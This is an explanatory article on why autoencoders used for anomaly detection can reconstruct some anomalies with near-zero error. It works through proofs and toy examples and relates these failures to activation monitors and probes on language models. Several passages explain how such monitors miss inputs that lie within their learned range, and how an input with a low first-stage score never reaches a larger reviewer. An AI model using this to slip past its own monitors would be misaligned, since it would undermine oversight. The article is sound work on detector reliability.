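# When autoencoders reconstruct anomalies well, and what this means for monitors of model activations

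## How reconstruction detectors and activation monitors work

Anomaly detection is the task of finding examples that do not belong with the rest of a dataset, such as a scratched part on an assembly line or a burst of strange traffic on a company network. A classifier trained on past anomalies is of limited use because anomalies are rare, varied and often unlike any seen before. A common alternative is to train a neural network only on ordinary examples and flag any input it then handles badly. The network is usually an autoencoder, which compresses its input and tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, list predictive maintenance, intrusion detection, medical imaging and video surveillance among the autoencoder's uses, and note that many of these are safety-critical.

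AI researchers have since applied the idea to the activations of large language models, which are the numbers a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. They hope to detect when the model or its user is doing something harmful. Some autoencoders have a known weakness: they reconstruct abnormal inputs as well as normal ones, so the anomalies go undetected. Not every activation monitor uses reconstruction, so how far this weakness applies depends on what each monitor measures.

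### From reconstruction to alarm

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $g$ takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and turns it into a restricted representation $z = g(x)$, the code. The decoder $h$ takes the code and produces a reconstruction $\hat{x} = h(z)$, which is again a list of $n$ numbers. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the two lists:

$$E(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

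If the input is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (3, 2), the squared differences sum to 4, which is the error. Bouman and Heskes divide this sum by $n$, which doesn't change how inputs rank. Some related networks corrupt the input instead of compressing it. For example, a denoiser is trained to recover a clean image from one with added noise. Here, "reconstructor" means any learned model that compresses or corrupts an input and then reconstructs the original as closely as it can.

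To build a detector, an engineer trains the reconstructor on normal data, examples that the detector should treat as ordinary. This setting is called semi-supervised, or one-class classification in older papers. The engineer then picks a threshold $\tau$, such as the error that 95 percent of new normal examples stay below, and the detector flags every input with $E(x) > \tau$. An anomaly score based on the reconstruction error is called an error score.

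Everything rests on one assumption: training on normal data makes normal data, and only normal data, easy to reconstruct. Training does work towards the first half of this. With $m$ training examples $x_1, \dots, x_m$, it lowers the average

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E(x_i)$$

and if it succeeds, inputs much like the training examples usually come back with small errors too. But no anomaly appears anywhere in the sum. Two reconstructors can agree on every training example, reach exactly the same loss, and differ by any amount on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The extreme case is a network that simply copies. Its training loss is a perfect zero, its error on every anomaly is also zero, and as a detector it is worthless. Researchers call this solution the identity shortcut.

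Designers guard against copying with a bottleneck, which restricts what passes from encoder to decoder. The code may have few dimensions or few active entries, carry added noise, or consist of a short text. The reconstructor then can't return every possible input, and training pushes it to use its capacity on patterns in the normal data. Its learned range is the set of all outputs it can still produce. Any input reconstructed with zero error lies in this range, so the detector can miss anomalies that lie there too. Bouman and Heskes prove that the range of a linear network contains points arbitrarily far from every training example. In the worst case they describe, an anomaly's reconstruction error is no higher than that of any training example, so the detector ranks it among the most normal inputs.

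Some designs restrict the decoder's input more tightly. One uses a memory bank, a stored set of normal patterns from which the decoder must build every reconstruction. Another uses vector quantization, which replaces each vector in the code with the nearest entry in a finite learned codebook.

A detector can also ignore the reconstruction error and compute a code score, an anomaly score based on the autoencoder's compressed representation of the input (the code). Suppose the code is a single number and normal inputs have codes between 0 and 1. If an input has the code 50 and the decoder rebuilds it exactly, its error score is zero but its code score is very high. The decoder might also badly reconstruct an input whose code is 0.5, which gives that input a high error score and an unremarkable code score. Bouman and Heskes warn against treating code scores as a solution, because adversarial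 anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, thousands of numbers long in a large model, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. The term "activations" covers all the vectors a neural network computes between input and output, but activation monitors usually use the residual stream because it carries the results of earlier layers to later ones.

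An activation monitor is a detector that reads a model's activations to flag unusual or harmful behaviour. A large part of its appeal is that it needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed the vectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a simple monitor on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token. Running even a 4-billion-parameter model as a separate reviewer takes about 8 billion operations per token. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, gives a newer reason to monitor activations. More of a capable model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less than they used to.

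The monitors in current research measure four rather different things.

Supervised probes are small classifiers trained on labelled activations. The simplest is linear. It multiplies the activation vector $x$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

When $p$ passes a threshold, the system intervenes. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long vector and, in training, average the probe's raw output over 16 tokens, so that a single unusual token does not get a whole exchange flagged. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, which carries a state from token to token. They trained it on more than a million labelled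 chunks of conversation. Supervised probes do not reconstruct activations, so they cannot fail in the way autoencoders do. They can fail in other ways on unfamiliar material. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

A probe also needs examples of the harm it is to detect. Distance and density scores do without them, since they describe only what normal activations look like. The standard distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the mean of the normal data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction. With mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ it is

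$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

If normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two, a step of 10 along the first gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1 and the same step along the second gives a distance of 10. Density scores fit a probability distribution to the normal activations and flag inputs to which it gives low density. For a single Gaussian, the two approaches rank inputs identically, because the log-density decreases linearly with $D(x)^2$. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the Mahalanobis distance on residual-stream activations, along with several related scores. One of these, the local outlier factor, compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours. A small trusted dataset does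 not vary in every direction of the high-dimensional activation space, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. For one of its Gaussian scores, the paper therefore projected the data onto the directions in which the trusted examples do vary, so that score cannot detect any departure outside those directions.

Error scores carry the factory-floor method over directly. An engineer trains a reconstructor on activations from ordinary text and flags activations that it rebuilds badly. For language models the most familiar reconstructor is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which has many features, often far more than the activation vector has entries, but lets only a few of them be active for any one input. In its basic form it computes

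$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $f(x)$ is the vector of feature strengths, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

with the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ held to a fixed length, so that the network cannot dodge the penalty by shrinking its features and stretching the columns. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of using features. A common variant, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features. Either way the bottleneck is the number of active features, since the code itself may well be longer than the input. Researchers built SAEs mainly to break activations into pieces that a person can interpret, and detection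 came as a second use.

Monitors can also use the reconstructor's code. An SAE's code is a list of features, and Johnston and colleagues tested a simple score on it, the number of currently active features that were never active on trusted data. The code can also be text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that turn an activation into a written description and rebuild the activation from it. These kinds of monitor can overlap. For example, an engineer can train a supervised probe on SAE features, which produces a classifier that takes a code as its input.

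### What the laboratories run

Most published accounts of working systems describe supervised probes. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According to the forum post *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, OpenAI's classifiers inspect every token the model produces. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built their probe into two widely used programs for serving language models. In one of them, they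 found that output speed fell by only 0.6 percent when an extra graphics processor ran the probe.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors that use tools to translate activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Measuring a detector

The usual summary of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random anomaly $A$ above a random normal example $N$, with ties counting half:

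$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(A) > s(N)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(A) = s(N)\big)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every anomaly scores above every normal example. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, it may not reflect performance at the one threshold an operator uses. The false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate is a more direct measure. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector catches, say, 95 percent of the anomalies, then measures the share of normal examples it also flags.

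The two measures can disagree badly, and for reconstruction detectors this may happen because they reconstruct some anomalies too well. One detector might score 90 percent of anomalies above every normal example but reconstruct the other 10 percent so well that they score below every normal example. Its AUROC would be 0.90, but to catch 95 percent of the anomalies, the operator would have to lower the threshold until it flagged all the normal data too, a false-positive rate of 100 percent. Another detector might score 10 percent of normal examples above all the anomalies and the rest below them. Its AUROC would also be 0.90, but it would catch 95 percent of the anomalies at a false-positive rate of 10 percent.

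When harmful inputs are rare, even a detector with a small false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detects 93.1 percent of harmful chunks when the threshold is set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations. If those rates applied to a million exchanges, and one in 10,000 were harmful (a figure chosen only for illustration), the probe would catch 93 of the 100 harmful exchanges and raise about 50,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 540 would be real. With the same detection rate and a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, there would be about 500 false alarms, and about one alarm in six would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to drop below 0.01 percent. Alfano and colleagues chose difficult harmless conversations for calibration, so the probe would probably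 raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

Laboratories reduce false alarms by having a monitor that uses little compute pass some inputs to one that uses more. In the trial by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system would have refused 0.05 percent. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's score alone when it is very high or very low, and send the remaining cases, around 8 percent of the total in one configuration, to a language model. Escalation corrects only false alarms. If the first monitor gives a harmful input a low score, as an autoencoder does with an anomaly that it reconstructs well, the input never reaches the second.

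### Unusual and harmful inputs

Distance, density and error scores all measure how unusual an input is. Operators mostly care whether it is harmful, but unusual inputs can be harmless and harmful inputs can be typical.

Harmless novelty was a problem in experiments by Johnston and colleagues. Their test models answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. A detector fitted only to Alice prompts can do well by reacting to an unfamiliar name, without detecting the faulty reasoning. When the researchers spread each role over 16 names and tested with names in both roles that were new to the detector, a Mahalanobis detector on the model Mistral 7B did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

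Harmful activity that looks ordinary is the more worrying case. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common and valuable requests for help with defence. Alfano and colleagues label techniques such as network scanning harmful only when the purpose is malicious. An attacker's scan and an administrator's scan may produce much the same activations over long stretches, which would give an anomaly detector little basis for telling them apart, however well or badly it reconstructs them. A supervised probe has a better chance because it can learn from labels which small differences matter.

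The normal data can contain harmful examples too. A company that fits a detector to last month's traffic also fits it to any attacks that went unnoticed that month. Bouman and Heskes cite several earlier studies in which autoencoders readily reconstructed anomalies that were in their training data.

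## Zero error far from the training data

A linear autoencoder can still reconstruct anomalies well when its training data contains none, because its learned range extends far beyond the normal examples. Bouman and Heskes prove this using a 1988 result by Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp, starting from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method for summarising data with fewer numbers.

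### The proof for linear networks

PCA finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. Suppose each example has $n$ numbers and the dataset has mean zero. PCA keeps the $d$ strongest directions, with $d$ smaller than $n$. Each is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, and together they form the columns of an $n \times d$ matrix $V$. The encoder reads off an input's coordinates along these directions, and the decoder turns the coordinates back into a point:

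$$g(x) = V^\top x, \qquad h(z) = Vz, \qquad \hat{x} = VV^\top x$$

The $d$ directions span a subspace, which is a line if $d=1$ and a plane if $d=2$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the point in the subspace closest to $x$.

Now choose any $d$ numbers $c$ and let $a = Vc$, a point in the subspace. The columns of $V$ have length 1 and meet at right angles, so $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, and

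$$VV^\top a = V(V^\top V)c = Vc = a$$

PCA returns $a$ unchanged, with zero error. Nothing in the calculation limits the size of $c$.

It remains to show that $a$ can be far from the data. Let $p_i = VV^\top x_i$ be the reconstruction of a training example $x_i$. The line from $x_i$ to $p_i$ is perpendicular to the subspace, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|x_i - a\|^2 = \|x_i - p_i\|^2 + \|p_i - a\|^2 \ge \|p_i - a\|^2$$

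Moving $a$ along the subspace away from $p_i$ therefore increases its distance from $x_i$ without limit. But this might bring $a$ closer to another example, so Bouman and Heskes start at the outer edge of the projected data and move outwards. A cruder argument also works, because if $R$ is the length of the longest training example and $c$ is longer than $R + \delta$, then $a$ is more than $\delta$ away from every example.

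A linear autoencoder does the same thing with learned matrices. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that at the lowest possible training loss, it uses the PCA subspace, possibly with different coordinates. Its encoder is then $CV^\top$ and its decoder $VC^{-1}$ for some invertible matrix $C$. The decoder times the encoder is $VV^\top$, so the proof carries over. Extra linear layers don't change this, because they multiply out to a single matrix. With bias terms, the best solution subtracts the mean of the data and later adds it back, so the subspace passes through the mean.

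This differs from the identity shortcut, because the network alters every input outside its subspace. Its error is

$$E(x) = \|(I - VV^\top)x\|^2$$

the squared distance from $x$ to the subspace. An input's position along the subspace has no effect on the score.

The proof shows that such anomalies exist, but not how often they occur. A plane in three-dimensional space has no volume, so a point chosen at random would almost never fall exactly on it. But an attacker who knows $V$ can compute a suitable point directly, and a natural anomaly only has to fall close to the subspace to get a low score.

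### Three anomalies and one plane

For example, a machine might have two pumps and normally run one at a time, at a pressure between 1 and 2. Two sensors measure the pump pressures, and a third measures vibration and normally reads 0. Half the normal points have the form $(t, 0, 0)$ and half the form $(0, t, 0)$, with $t$ uniform from 1 to 2. A linear autoencoder with a two-dimensional code learns the plane where the third reading is 0 and reconstructs all the normal data perfectly.

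Three anomalies test it. In M (middle), both pumps run at 0.75. In F (far), one pump runs at 10, five times its normal maximum. In L (lifted), the pressures are normal but the vibration sensor reads 0.4, which lifts the point off the plane.

| Point | Readings | Distance to nearest possible normal point | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal example | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| M | (0.75, 0.75, 0) | 0.79 | 0 |
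| F | (10, 0, 0) | 8 | 0 |
| L | (1.5, 0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The detector catches only L, the closest of the three anomalies to the normal data. It misses F, the reading that would worry an engineer most. If the three anomalies are equally common, the AUROC is two thirds, because L has a higher error than every normal point while M and F tie with them. A little noise in the vibration sensor lowers the AUROC to about one third. Normal points then have small errors while M and F still have almost none, so M and F rank as more normal than nearly all the normal data.

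M and F escape detection for different reasons. The network reconstructs F by extrapolating a pattern beyond the range covered in training. It reconstructs M by interpolating, since M lies halfway between $(1.5, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5, 0)$, in a gap between two groups of normal points. M is also the mean of the normal data, so a score based on distance from the mean would give it the lowest possible value.

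### Networks that bend

Practical autoencoders contain nonlinear functions, which could in principle bend the learned range away from such points. Bouman and Heskes first give a case where the nonlinearity doesn't prevent perfect reconstruction far from the data. All the normal points lie on the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, and the network has a single hidden ReLU unit. Say the points run from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the encoder computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and the decoder returns $(z/2, z/2)$. The network reconstructs every normal point exactly. It also reconstructs (100, 100) exactly, because the unit is active there, as it was on the training data, so the network is still linear. At (−5, −5), however, the ReLU outputs 0, the decoder returns (0, 0), and the squared error is 50.

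To see what happens with more units, Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data and mapped the error over the surrounding area. They drew 100 points from one Gaussian cluster, 100 from each of two clusters, or 100 from a noisy banana-shaped curve, $x_2 = x_1^2$. Most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, so the code was a single number. For the curve, they also trained a larger network with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units. They used red to mark the places where the squared error, averaged over the two coordinates, was below 0.1.

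With ReLU units and one cluster, a red area appeared well outside the data, where the error was lower than in much of the region of normal points. The red areas were larger still for the banana-shaped data, even with the larger network. The cause is the same as on the diagonal. Far enough out in a given direction, no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear and its learned range continues in a straight line. If the encoder and decoder don't match perfectly along that line, the error eventually rises. With two clusters, a red area also appeared between them. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the units responsible had barely changed from their random starting values.

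Sigmoid units worked better far from the training data. On one cluster, the low-error region ended roughly where the data did. This is expected because a sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1. If the last hidden layer uses sigmoids, the linear layer after it can only produce points within some radius $R$ of the origin. An input $x$ longer than $R$ must then have an error of at least $(\|x\| - R)^2$. Such a network can still return F if $R$ is more than 10.

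It can also still miss M. With two clusters, the sigmoid network had a band of low error between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. No point in the band had a lower error than every normal point, but much of the band had lower errors than many normal points.

Bouman and Heskes sort activation functions by smoothness and conclude that those with a kink, such as ReLU, are the most prone to extrapolation. Whether a function is bounded seems to matter more. Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, has no kink, but it also approaches a straight line for large inputs, so it should extrapolate in much the same way. Bouman and Heskes note that bounded functions can make deep networks harder to train, because the training signal fades as it passes back through many sigmoid layers. This is largely why engineers stopped using sigmoids in deep networks.

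### Other explanations

Other researchers attribute the good reconstruction of anomalies to different causes. M and F are a quick check on each, because a cause absent from the pump example cannot be necessary for the failure.

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, points to the size of the input. An image of all zeros is the extreme case, since a network without bias terms returns all zeros and makes no error. More generally, a ReLU network computes $\hat{x} = \Gamma x + B$ wherever the same units are active, for some matrix $\Gamma$ and vector $B$. It follows that

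$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \le \|I - \Gamma\|\,\|x\| + \|B\|$$

so the ceiling on the error comes down as the input shrinks. This matters for anyone who reconstructs activations, because image classifiers tend to produce smaller activations for unfamiliar images. Zhou tested it with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and with crops from another image collection, TinyImageNet, as the anomalies. A detector that reconstructed pixels had an AUROC of 0.892. When it reconstructed the classifier's activations instead, the AUROC fell to 0.367, worse than guessing. Dividing each error by the length of the activation vector raised it to 0.986. The size of the effect varied with the anomalies. On resized TinyImageNet images, the switch to activations lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.801.

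Small size can't explain why the autoencoder reconstructs M and F well. Normal points in the pump example have lengths from 1 to 2. M's length of 1.06 is within that range, and F's length of 10 is well above it. Zhou's inequality gives only an upper limit on the error, which is 10 for F, while the actual error is 0. Dividing the error by the input's length doesn't help detect such anomalies, because an error of 0 stays 0.

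Zhou also argues that an input's error is a valid measure of abnormality only if its code falls among the codes of normal data and the decoder can turn those codes back into normal data. If the code is the two pump pressures, L has the code (1.5, 0), which normal inputs also produce, so its error is informative. M and F have the codes (0.75, 0.75) and (10, 0), which no normal input produces, so their errors are uninformative.

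In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) attribute the good reconstruction of anomalies to features that normal and abnormal data share. They studied variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a probability distribution over codes and can also estimate how likely the input is. Their models were hierarchical, with a stack of codes ranging from fine detail at the bottom to overall content at the top. A model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as clothes. Its likelihood estimate detected digits with an AUROC of 0.268, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

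To find out why, the researchers trained a second model on digits. The two models' features were strongly correlated in early layers and less so in later layers. The researchers then discarded the fine-detail codes and let the clothing model fill in the detail from what it had learned. The more codes they replaced, the more its reconstructions of digits looked like clothing. A score that compares the likelihood estimate with and without the fine-detail codes reached an AUROC of 0.984. Havtorn and colleagues expect this score to fail on anomalies that differ from normal data only in low-level statistics.

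Bouman and Heskes prove that badly placed anomalies exist, but their proof doesn't explain why ordinary images that no attacker designed might be among them. Shared features do explain this. Edges and strokes correspond to the two pump axes, and a digit is a new combination of familiar pieces, much as M is. Shared features explain F less well, since it is a familiar piece in an extreme amount. An autoencoder can also reconstruct either M or F without being a deep network with layers of features.

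In *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) explain that an autoencoder can reconstruct anomalies well because they are simple. Their autoencoder compressed 40 by 40 pixel images of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, to 32 numbers. Jets from top quarks typically have three prongs, while "QCD jets", which come from lighter quarks or gluons, tend to concentrate their energy in the centre. The autoencoder detected top jets well after training on QCD jets, but it did worse than random at detecting QCD jets after training on top jets. The AUROCs, calculated from the paper's summary figures, are roughly 0.92 and 0.37. Whichever jets it trained on, the autoencoder reconstructed the simpler QCD images better, and the error generally rose with the number of non-zero pixels.

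The network also reconstructed jets poorly. After about 100 passes through the training data, it accurately rebuilt the four brightest pixels of a typical top jet but missed most of the dim ones. The researchers brightened the dim pixels by taking the fourth root of every intensity, which brought both AUROCs close to 0.7. Still, none of the detectors trained on top jets beat a rule that counted non-zero pixels.

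Finke and colleagues thus describe a case where much of the error comes from detail that the network never learned to reproduce. The pump autoencoder has no such error, and simplicity doesn't explain which anomalies it misses. M and L each have two non-zero readings, but it catches only L. The jet results matter mainly as a warning about testing, because success on one type of anomaly may reflect only that those anomalies are more complex than the normal data. Swapping the normal and abnormal classes is an easy way to check for this.

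### Topology and false alarms

*Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) shows that the shape of the normal data can produce the opposite error, in which normal points are reconstructed badly. Suppose the normal points form a circle and the code is a single number. An angle specifies any point on a circle, but the encoder is continuous, so its output must return to its starting value after a full turn. Every value between its lowest and highest therefore encodes at least two points, and the decoder can reconstruct only one of them correctly. Training concentrates the resulting errors in a small arc. In the experiments, the error there was about 1,000 times that of a typical point, so a detector would raise false alarms on the arc even though it is as normal as the rest of the circle.

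Batson and colleagues attribute the missed anomalies to interpolation rather than topology. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on a sphere, leaving out a band around the equator. The network usually failed at one place on the equator and reconstructed the rest of it with low error. They repeated the test on a bowl-shaped surface, which has no topological obstacle, and left the bottom out of the training data. The network reconstructed the bottom with much lower error than the rim.

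They also simulated a search for a new particle. Each event consisted of three particles described by 12 numbers, but conservation of energy and momentum, together with the particles' known masses, left five free dimensions, so they used a five-number code. Training excluded events in which the combined squared mass of two of the particles was within 10 percent of 0.25, in the simulation's units. The anomalies were events at exactly that value. Their reconstruction errors had nearly the same distribution as those of normal events. A threshold that flagged about 3 in 10,000 normal events flagged about 7 in 10,000 anomalies. With a longer code, the anomalies had slightly lower errors than the normal events, and a shorter code raised the errors of both alike.

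Batson and colleagues expect autoencoders to extrapolate badly, which helps detection, whereas Bouman and Heskes found that they can extrapolate too well. The two claims concern different points. When normal data lie on a curve, a ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond the last examples, so points on that line have small errors and points further along the true curve have large ones. In the pump example, the normal data lie on straight lines, so F has a small error and is not flagged.

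Matching the code to the shape of the data removes many of the false alarms. Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, rescale the code so that it always lies on a sphere or another surface with the topology of the normal data. An autoencoder with a spherical code reconstructed a whole sphere accurately, while one with a flat two-number code failed badly at some points. A spherical code is also bounded, so a given decoder can't reproduce inputs arbitrarily far away. But it doesn't help detect anomalies like M. Ngairangbam and colleagues expect an autoencoder to reconstruct anomalies well when they lie inside the surface that the normal data form, and they mainly study anomalies that don't. Batson and colleagues train many networks and take the median result, but this method has the same limit. The networks fail in different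 places, so the median removes the false alarms, but they all interpolate across the gap where the anomalies lie.

### A theorem in favour of detection

*Two-Layer Convolutional Autoencoders Trained on Normal Data Provably Detect Unseen Anomalies* (Chen and Liu, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Bouman and Heskes. Chen and Liu analyse how the weights of a small convolutional network change during training. Such a network slides small filters, called kernels, across its input. They define a "cone set" for each feature of the normal data and prove that training draws the kernels into these sets. The network rebuilds every input from its kernels, and because these align better with normal features than with those of anomalies, it reconstructs anomalies with larger errors. Experiments on synthetic data support the theory, and visualisations of training on real data show a similar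 pattern.

Their analysis assumes an autoencoder with two convolutional layers, trained only on normal data. The gap it predicts also requires anomalies to contain features that the kernels match less well than normal ones. L meets this condition because its vibration reading points in a direction that never occurred in training, so the network cannot reconstruct it. M and F do not, since M combines two familiar directions and F lies farther than normal along one of them.

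The two results are therefore compatible. Bouman and Heskes prove that some anomalies have no error, and Chen and Liu explain why anomalies with unfamiliar features have more error than normal data. The condition can fail in practice, as it did when Havtorn and colleagues fed digits to a model of clothing, because digits and clothes share many low-level features. To rely on the theorem, an engineer has to know that future anomalies will resemble L, which training data with only normal examples cannot establish.

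## The digit experiment and the width of the bottleneck

Unfamiliar features are easy to list for three sensors but much harder to list for pictures, so Bouman and Heskes also tested a convolutional autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained it only on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and gave it a code of two numbers. A code this narrow rules out the identity shortcut, and a researcher can plot every possible code on a flat page.

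### An image that is no digit

They laid a grid over the plane of codes, decoded each grid point into an image, and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed that image. The codes for the 4s and 5s lay in separate areas, with the 7s between them. Outside all three areas, near the code (−4.2, −5.2), the decoded image had an error of only 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed normal digit. That image shares strokes with the training digits but isn't recognisable as any of them.

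Part of this gap probably exists because the image came from the decoder, so it has none of the handwriting quirks that two numbers can't record. A real digit does have them, so the autoencoder always reconstructs it with some error. The search proves that a meaningless image can rank as more normal than every training example, but it doesn't measure how often a real 3 or 8 would.

An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s had a similar weak spot where the two groups of codes met. The image decoded from there was a blend of both digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on normal data was 1.61. Another low-error area with few training examples contained 1s drawn on a diagonal, which a user would want the detector to accept. The failures depended on the choice of normal digits and on the random starting weights, and some low-error areas disappeared after one pass through the training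 data and returned after the next. Someone who has only normal data can't tell whether the finished network has these failures.

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt this autoencoder and scored it on the seven real digits left out of training. The AUROC was 0.866 with the two-number code and 0.893 with a nine-number code. Two numbers were therefore too few to represent the normal digits well, even though they could already represent an image that is not a digit.

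### Join blindness and meet preference

Yamaç and colleagues explain this with geometry. They build on a hypothesis from *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (Yamaç, Duman and colleagues, 2026) that a successful network maps its inputs onto a compact collection of lower-dimensional pieces. Each normal group, such as the 4s, varies in only some directions, and near any one point those directions span a flat space. The union of these spaces is the set of points that lie in at least one of them. The join is everything you can get by adding points from different groups, and the meet is what all the groups have in common.

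In the pump example, the groups' spaces are the two pressure axes. Their union is the pair of axes, their join is the plane containing both, and their meet is the point (0, 0, 0).

Join blindness occurs when the learned range grows from the union towards the join, and the network also returns mixtures of normal groups. A linear network cannot avoid this, because if it returns (1.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1.5, 0) unchanged, it must also return their midpoint, M, unchanged. Only a nonlinear network can cover both axes and leave out the rest of the plane. Yamaç and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the normal groups were two lines and the anomalies lay in the plane between them. A linear autoencoder with a two-number code had an AUROC of 0.456, and one with ReLU units had an AUROC of 1.000.

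The opposite failure, called meet preference, occurs when the code is too small to hold all the directions in which normal data varies. Suppose three equally common groups share one direction, along which each has a variance of 1, and each group also has a private direction, along which it has a variance of 2. In the pooled data, the shared direction still has a variance of 1, but each private direction has a variance of only 2/3, because two thirds of the examples don't vary along it. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code therefore keeps the shared direction and discards the private directions that distinguish the groups. It then reconstructs normal examples with large errors, which raise false alarms.

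The union is the best target among ranges that contain all the normal data, because enlarging a range can only bring it closer to an anomaly. Reconstruction error equals distance to the range only if the network returns the nearest point in the range, which a trained autoencoder may not do. The geometric argument also applies better to M than to F. Yamaç and colleagues treat both interpolation and extrapolation as signs that the range is too wide, but F lies on the axis of a single pump, so if each group's space is a whole line, even the ideal union contains F.

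### Push-and-pull training

Reconstruction loss gives a network no reason to leave out the space between groups. Yamaç and colleagues supply one by damaging normal examples during training. They take a normal input $x$, add a perturbation $e$, and let $r$ be what the network returns for $x+e$. With ordinary distances, as in the digit experiment, the loss is

$$L(x,e) = \|r-x\| + \max\big(0,\ \alpha\|e\| - \|r-(x+e)\|\big)$$

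The left-hand term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean example, and the other term pushes it away from the damaged one until the distance between the reconstruction and the damaged example reaches $\alpha$ times the size of the damage. The full training objective adds this weighted loss to the usual error on undamaged examples, and may include a penalty that keeps the code sparse. When $\alpha = 0$, the second term has no effect and the network is an ordinary denoiser.

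The perturbation (−0.75, 0.75, 0) moves the normal point (1.5, 0, 0) to M. The linear autoencoder with a two-number code returns M unchanged, so for $\alpha = 1$ the pull and push terms are both 1.06, the length of the perturbation. A network that returned (1.5, 0, 0) instead would have a loss of zero and a large reconstruction error on M.

Now suppose that the training perturbations change only the vibration reading. The linear autoencoder already removes such changes, so its push-and-pull loss is zero and does not penalize it for returning M. If the push term is at most $\varepsilon$ for some damaged input, the distance between that input and its reconstruction is at least $\alpha\|e\| - \varepsilon$. The method's main limit, which Yamaç and colleagues state, is that this guarantee holds only for perturbations sampled in training. Protecting the whole join would require perturbations that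 reach all of it.

Badly chosen perturbations can also do harm. For example, shifting (1.5, 0, 0) by 0.2 along the first axis gives (1.7, 0, 0), which is another normal point. The pull term then trains the autoencoder to output 1.5 as the first coordinate for this point, while the ordinary reconstruction term trains it to output 1.7.

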